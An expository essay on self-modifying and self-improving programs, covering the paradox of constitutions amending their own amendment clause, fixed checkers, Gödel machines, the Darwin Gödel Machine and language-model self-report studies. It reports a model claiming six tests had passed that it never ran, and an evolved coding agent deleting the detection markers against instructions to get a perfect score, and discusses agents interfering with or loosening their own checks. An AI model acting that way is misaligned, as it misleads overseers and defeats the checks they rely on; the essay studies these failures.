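The update only moves the arm, lowering it if it is up and raising it if it is down. Starting from state 1, updating and then labelling gives 2 × (state 2), while labelling and then updating gives 1 × (state 2), so U and D don't commute. The same happens from every other state, and if R is D, the program counts as strongly self-modifying. Yet it never changes line 1. The property "line 1 counts red balls" commutes with all three operators, so the program is also weakly self-modifying.

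If U and D do not commute, that shows only that the update moves the system from one label to another. Perrier is concerned with systems that rewrite the labelling scheme itself. D is fixed in this example, so to represent those systems the model would need a D that can change from one step to the next.

The exception for terms that cancel is also more important than Perrier suggests in describing it as requiring special algebraic relations. Suppose R records only what line 1 counts and ignores the arm. R is still built from D, and it commutes with U. The same is true of any self-description that leaves out exactly what the update changes, and most useful descriptions leave out a lot.

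Perrier also calls strong self-modification "the liar writ large", after the liar sentence ("This sentence is false"). The comparison rests on a result that a system's description of itself after a change can differ from the one it gets by applying the change to its old description. That difference is not a contradiction, and nothing in Perrier's conditions corresponds to the liar sentence's denial of its own truth. A program whose old description no longer fits can make a new one.

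The informal idea is still plausible for a single change, but it doesn't follow that some part must survive every change. The program could replace a different one of its four lines each night. Three lines would stay the same each night, but after four nights none of the original lines would be left. Whether the result is still the same program depends on the standard used, as Perrier accepts. One standard Perrier lists is causal provenance, or where a system came from, which an edit can't change even if it erases the record of it.

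### A constitution that amends its own amendment clause

The legal philosopher Alf Ross found a similar puzzle in constitutional law. Many constitutions have a clause that explains how to amend them, and Ross asked whether people can use that clause to amend itself.

Suppose the existing clause requires three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment within seven years, and a proposed new clause requires two-thirds within five. Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of a book on the puzzle, sets out Ross's reasoning, which in this case goes as follows:

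1. An amendment is valid if and only if it meets the existing clause's condition.
2. The new clause has met that condition.
3. So the new clause is valid, which means that an amendment is valid if and only if it meets the *new* clause's condition.

Line 3 contradicts line 1, because an amendment ratified by 35 of 50 states in four years would be valid under the new clause and invalid under the old one. A conclusion validly drawn from consistent premises can't contradict them, so Ross inferred that an amendment clause can't authorise its own replacement.

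Most people reply that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Ross answers that the new clause gets its authority only from the old one, so the old clause must still be a premise when the deduction produces the new one.

Writing dates into the rule would remove the contradiction: "on any day, an amendment is valid if and only if it meets the condition in force on that day." But this rule is above both clauses, and nobody can use either clause to change it. Ross's own solution was similar, an unwritten rule superior to the constitution that authorises such changes. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, objects that this makes one rule absolutely unchangeable. Suber describes the same choice in *The Dilemma*, where rules of change must either apply to themselves or depend on an endless series of higher rules.

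Ross also objected that an article is meaningless to the extent that it refers to itself, as Clark explains in *Self-Amendment Paradox*. H. L. A. Hart replied that a clause such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" also refers to other things, which give it a definite meaning. Hart seems to be right, and quines show that programs can refer to their own text.

Suber thinks that the contradiction in self-amendment is probably real but that law can tolerate it. By his count, 47 of the 50 American states had amended their own amendment clauses, and no court had struck down such a change. He argues that a rule is valid law because officials and the public accept it as law, not because it can be deduced from older law. If new law had to be deduced from old law, no legal system could have begun, because its first rules would have needed earlier rules to authorise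 them.

A program can replace its own rule for approving changes more easily than a constitution can. If the red-ball program overwrites the routine that approves changes, the new routine takes over because the machine runs whatever is in its memory. The hardware plays the role that public acceptance plays in Suber's account, and its lowest-level rules, in Hofstadter's phrase, "run without permission". A program that must prove that the new routine's approvals will be correct still faces a difficulty, but it is the Löbian obstacle rather than Ross's contradiction.

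Suber also describes a "see-saw method", which avoids strict self-amendment. A constitution with two amendment procedures can use A to change B, then B to change A, and so on. Neither procedure changes itself, but both can be changed. An agent with two checking routines could do the same. Each change would then rely on a routine it doesn't alter, even though no part of the system would be permanently protected from change. However, the two procedures may not be able to reach every possible pair of rules from where they start.

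Some amendments are supposed to be irrevocable. Hart distinguished a *continuing* power, which can do anything except limit itself permanently, from a *self-embracing* power, which can also limit itself permanently. British lawyers have debated whether Parliament could abolish the House of Lords, which would have to agree to its own abolition. Parliament could make the abolition irrevocable only if it had a self-embracing power. A robot has a self-embracing power over its own utility function if it can burn line 1 into a permanent chip and then destroy the tool it used.

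Suber argues that a later generation can repeal even a law declared irrevocable, if enough people accept the repeal. He calls this contingent immutability. The term also describes most protected parts of machines. The supervisor protects line 1 only while it keeps running, and someone can still replace a permanent chip.

### A fixed top level for a self-improving agent

Designers who want an agent to improve itself could let it change every part of itself, or they could keep the routine that approves changes fixed and let the agent change everything below it, including its planner and its model of the world.

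The main advantage of a fixed top level is that designers have to get it right only once. It can be short, and they can examine it before the agent starts. No checker has to verify another checker, so the Löbian obstacle to replacing one checker with another doesn't arise. The standard for approving changes also can't drift through a long series of small errors. And the agent may lose little flexibility, since a fixed interpreter can run any program in its language, and people learn new ways of thinking while their neurons follow the same rules.

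However, a fixed checker can limit how much the rest of the agent can improve. Suppose checking takes 10% of the time the agent needs for each improvement. Even if the other 90% falls to zero, the agent will improve only ten times as fast. It will also never be able to approve changes that the original checker couldn't. If the checker accepts only proofs from PA, it will always reject a routine whose safety depends on the theorem that the player wins every hydra game. If the checker has a bug that lets through dangerous changes, the agent can't fix that either.

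An embedded agent may also be able to leave the checker behind. The robot arm could build a second robot that doesn't have one. Fallenstein and Soares make the related point that a formal model can't capture this kind of self-improvement if it requires the agent to keep one particular architecture. They start instead from a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent at each moment is just a policy, and the environment determines the next policy with probability

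ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁, …, πₜ).

Here πₜ is the policy at time t. Nothing inside the agent has to last from one step to the next, but the model uses a single function u, with values from 0 to 1, to score the whole sequence of policies. The agent may lose or rewrite its own goals while u stays the same.

A checker meant to cover everything the arm builds needs a rule for what counts as a change to the agent. It has to apply that rule itself or pass the question to a higher checker, which would have the same problem. Courts are in this position when someone disputes their authority to hear a case. Suber, in *Other Selected Paradoxes and Reflexivities in Law*, calls a court's power to rule on its own jurisdiction a benign circle, because it prevents an endless series of appeals. But a court can also acquire authority it didn't have just by ruling that it has it. A checker with a faulty rule could make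 the opposite mistake and treat the second robot as outside its authority.

Replacing the fixed checker with two that amend each other would remove the permanent bottleneck, but also much of the protection. If checker A approves even one careless change that weakens B, B may then approve any change to A. Each checker would also have to rely on the other's proofs, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

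Designers could instead prevent the agent from changing the checker but let people change it. People could then correct a bad rule, and the arrangement would match how Suber thinks constitutions really work, with the final authority outside the text. It works only while people can tell a better checker from a worse one and the agent doesn't interfere with the replacement. The agent may have an incentive to interfere if the new checker would approve changes to its goal.

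A permanently fixed checker therefore makes most sense for an agent whose designers can foresee the kinds of changes it will make, such as faster routines for the same robot arm. An agent that will eventually redesign its own methods of proof needs either a checker that can change or people who can change it.

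## Self-rewriting programs and language models in practice

The Gödel machine is the best-known design for a program that may change every part of itself, including the routine that approves changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the design in detail, down to the individual instructions for building proofs. Nobody has built a full version, but since 2025 researchers have built programs that rewrite much of their own code and test the results.

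### How the Gödel machine approves a rewrite

The machine starts with two pieces of software. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, deals with the outside world. Meanwhile, a proof searcher looks for proofs about possible rewrites. Besides standard mathematics, it has axioms about:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the costs of computing and acting, and the rewards
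- the environment, as far as the designers know how it behaves
- the machine's own initial software, in full
- the utility function

Schmidhuber notes that the machine can hold its own full text because software can include a program that prints the software, as a quine does. The machine can also read part of its memory and add what it finds to a proof, along with the time step, as in "at step 7,775,555, these four bits were 1001". It can't read the pointer to the current instruction this way, because the pointer changes during the reading, but it can sometimes work out the pointer's value from the code.

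Suppose the red-ball program is a Gödel machine, and its proof searcher has written a candidate rewrite. The machine may run the rewrite only if it has proved that, at some time t in the near future,

u(run the rewrite at t) > u(keep searching at t).

Here u is the expected utility under the machine's current utility function. Once the machine has this proof, it waits until t and hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher and the utility function, except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. But a rewrite that made line 1 count blue balls would first have to be better according to the current line 1, so the machine is a realistic agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues.

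Schmidhuber's optimality theorem concerns the right-hand side of the inequality, the value of continuing to search. That value already includes the possibility of finding a better rewrite later, so when the machine proves the inequality, it also proves that waiting for an alternative would be worse. The resulting program still may not be the best possible one, because a much better rewrite might exist that the machine would never have found or whose value it couldn't have proved.

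The theorem needs the machine's axioms to be true, at least where they bear on the rewrite, and not just consistent, as it assumes. A machine with the false axiom "crates never slip" could be consistent and still prove that it should pull at every crate. The machine also can't prove its own consistency, so Fallenstein and Soares doubted that it could ever prove that a rewrite would be better than carrying on unchanged.

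Schmidhuber expected some proofs to be easy. For example, the machine might prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time the change takes, without calculating the utility of either option. The difficulty that Fallenstein and Soares found seems to affect even this case, because the comparison depends on what the unchanged machine would later prove.

### Why nobody has built one

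One problem is the time it takes to find a proof. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time proportional to its prior probability. If there are 10 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write the proof, the searcher may take around 10²³ steps to find it, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proved that the searcher is as fast as possible in a theoretical sense that ignores constant factors, but here the constant is 10²⁰. He hoped that the machine would soon find rewrites that made the searcher faster.

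The axioms are a harder problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a program that uses a language model to write code. The tool might help, or it might confuse the model, depending on the model's training. Nobody has the axioms needed to prove which will happen.

Schmidhuber accepted that his machine would have to ignore any improvement it couldn't prove, and added that humans "cannot do much either" in such cases. But engineers often adopt improvements without proof, because they can test them.

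### Replacing proofs with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine tries them out automatically. It is a population of coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and some code that gives the model tools and instructions. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite files. Zhang and colleagues then ran this loop 80 times:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
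2. Have the parent study the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and propose a new feature for itself.
3. Have the parent add the feature to a copy of its code, which makes a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

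Two comparisons suggest that self-modification helped. When the original agent did all the editing, progress soon levelled off. When the researchers kept only the latest agent, one bad edit made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. The gains also carried over to other tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so it hadn't just adapted to the tasks used to select it.

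The system never changed its language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, so these form a fixed top level. Because the archive keeps a bad agent's ancestors, the system can recover from a bad rewrite, whereas a Gödel machine may be unable to undo one it has approved.

### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the loop to fix a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call instead of making a real one. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

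To detect made-up tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. Each agent could score up to 2 for avoiding this. One agent reached 1.67 with real improvements, such as deleting made-up tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that added the markers, against its instructions, so the model could still make up tool calls without being detected.

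This is a form of wireheading, but it doesn't show that the agent foresaw the higher score and aimed for it, just as with the models that graded their own summaries. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't hide it.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten procedure turns an agent's failures into instructions for the next change. This works for coding agents because improving their own code is a coding task, but an agent that became better at poetry wouldn't necessarily become better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore combines the part that does tasks and the part that makes changes into a single program that can edit both.

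They ran this system on two new kinds of task at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0 to 71% on new papers, though the first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. An existing human-designed AI reviewer scored 63%. On reward design, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

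The researchers then moved the evolved agents to a third task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the part of each agent that modifies it. In 50 rounds, an evolved modifying part raised the score from 0 to about 0.62, even when it started with the original task-solving part. The original modifying part made no improvement in most runs. So the system had learned something general about how to improve agents. But when the evolved and original agents could both keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, they reached 0.64 and 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier learning gave the evolved agents a head start, but it isn't clear that it gave them anything more.

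The agents gained a crude form of self-knowledge from experience, much as people do. They wrote code to record their scores over time and kept notes on which changes had worked. In one note, an agent recorded that a recent version accepted 94% of papers and was right about only 52% of them, which it attributed to an overcorrection in the version before.

Other systems choose parents differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates a parent's promise from the results of all its descendants, because a parent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues,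 2026) describes a system that also lets an agent learn from how an agent in another line of descent handled the same task. On the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine. The two systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which method is better.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², which improves an agent that does AI research. In eight days without human help, it found seven successive improvements to its own code, including a new way of searching for solutions. It kept a change only if the new version did well on evaluations hidden from the agent. The best version matched or beat a leading research agent built by human engineers.

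### What a test can miss

All these systems need a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic gate can always give an answer, accept every real improvement, and reject everything else. Their proof uses a relative of the contrary program that pulls whichever crate the forecast didn't name. The proposed new version runs the gate on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. They also ruled out randomized gates that are wrong at most a third of the time on each proposal.

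A gate that accepts only proved improvements never accepts a bad change if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Proving that a new version succeeds where the old one fails may require proving that the old one would run forever, and no set of axioms can prove every case of this.

If the gate runs each new version for up to an hour and counts only what it achieves in that time, the gate can be right about that score every time. The contrary program can't prevent this, because it would first have to run the whole gate. That would use up its hour before it did anything useful, so it would score 0.

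But the timed score can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose an agent can solve all ten of its tasks but takes two hours over each, so its timed score is 0. The next version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and can no longer solve the tenth. Its timed score is 1, so the gate accepts it. Each later version solves one more task quickly and loses the ability to solve another. After five changes, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens without any attempt to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

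Tests also have random errors. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the total risk by giving each decision a share of a fixed error budget. For example, the first test might have a 2.5% chance of accepting a bad change, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625% and so on. The chance that the agent ever accepts a bad change is then at most 5%, however many changes it considers.

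This partly answers Yudkowsky's argument for demanding proof, which was that a constant risk at each of thousands of modifications adds up to near-certain disaster. The risk doesn't have to be constant, but later changes then need ever stronger evidence, and so more testing. The 5% also covers only changes that are bad by the chosen measure, so it doesn't protect against an agent that deletes the markers.

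### Changes that damage the ability to learn

An agent can also change how it learns. Suppose the red-ball program has records of 20 crates and uses a crate's weight to predict whether the crate will slip. It starts with a single cut-off weight, above which it predicts a slip. It can then allow two cut-offs, then three, and so on. More cut-offs never make the rule fit the records worse, and with 20 the rule can fit any pattern of slips, even one produced by chance. A perfect fit then gives the program no reason to expect the rule to work on the next crate.

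The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of cases for which the family can fit every possible pattern. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) applies this idea to all the rules an agent could reach by modifying itself. If the VC dimension of that collection is finite, some number of examples is enough for the agent to learn nearly the best rule in it, whatever the world is like. If it is infinite, no number of examples guarantees this.

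They propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new version must beat the old one by a set margin on data that neither has trained on, and its rules must stay within a limit fixed in advance. Together, these conditions limit how many times the agent can change. If its error rate is 30%, the lowest possible rate is 10%, and each change must remove at least 2 percentage points, it can make at most ten changes. The agent must not be able to loosen the conditions, because it might do so if that would raise its utility.

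The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every possible world. Large neural networks can also fit random patterns, yet they often learn well, so an agent that crossed the line might still learn. The result that an agent would keep crossing it also assumes a utility function that directly rewards a larger family of rules. Still, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that people correct an agent with a limited set of examples, and that an agent that has changed how it learns may no longer draw the intended lesson from them.

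### Do better theorem provers bring proof back?

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and some of their proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This improves the outlook for the Gödel machine's proof searcher, because a language model that writes good proofs doesn't have to work through 10²⁰ possibilities. The checker will reject a faulty proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

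Such provers should make it much easier to approve changes that have an exact specification. For example, the red-ball program could require a proof that no part of its new code can write to line 1.

Most of the improvements the Darwin Gödel Machine found are of another kind. For example, "Editing by line helps this model fix more bugs" isn't yet a mathematical statement. To make it one, someone would have to specify which bugs, how often each kind occurs, what counts as fixing them, and how the model will respond to the new tool. The model is a definite mathematical object, so its description could in principle go into the axioms, but that description contains billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to derive much about the model's behaviour from them. If the statement covers only 200 particular tasks, the easiest way to prove it is probably to run them.

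Mathematicians agree on what a famous conjecture states, but self-improvement mostly lacks an agreed statement to prove. A proof would also be only as good as the statement. If the statement defined success as the absence of markers in the record, the agent that removed the markers could satisfy it, and the proof would still be valid. No prover, however strong, removes the Löbian obstacle for an agent that has to trust its successor's proofs in general.

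### Language models have no line 1

The agents in these experiments can read and rewrite their own code, but any preferences they have come from the language model, which stays fixed.

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, a separate program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to improve the scores. The scoring rule is part of that program and isn't written as code in the finished model. Developers may also write a document describing the values they want the model to have. The model may be able to recite this document, but its choices may not follow it.

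The closest thing to a utility function in the Darwin Gödel Machine is the benchmark score, which is outside the agents. Neither the benchmark nor the weights can serve as line 1 does in the red-ball program, which both reads that line and uses it to choose its actions. If a language model has a utility function at all, it has to be inferred from the model's choices, as decision theorists do with people. Experiments are then needed to find out whether the model can describe its own preferences.

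### What models can report about themselves

In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to have new preferences. The models learned to choose between pairs of flats, loans, holidays and other options, using feature weightings that the researchers had picked at random. One weighting might make natural light count for much more than quiet. The training examples contained the choices but not the weightings. The researchers then asked the models how much each feature mattered to their decisions.

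The models' answers correlated at roughly 0.5 with the weightings that best explained their choices, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. Because the weightings were random, the models couldn't have got this result from common sense about flats. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so many of the answers were well off. After practising describing some of their preferences accurately, the models also described others better, and the correlation rose to about 0.75.

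Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested later that year whether models can detect a change to their internal state. He found the pattern of activity that a concept such as "bread" produces inside a model, added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the most favourable strength and position, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It rarely reported a thought when he had injected nothing. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

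In both experiments, the models had some access to facts about themselves that weren't in the text in front of them, but they were often wrong or noticed nothing. A model can also be confidently wrong about what it has just done, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported six tests it had never run. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

The theorems of Kleene, Gödel and Löb don't predict any of these numbers. Kleene's theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text, but a model with a complete copy of its weights might still be unable to report how much it values natural light. Löb's theorem limits what a system like PA can prove about its own proofs, and neither experiment required a model to prove anything. The theorem would be just as consistent with a model that detected every injected thought as it is with Claude Opus 4.1, which missed 80% of them.
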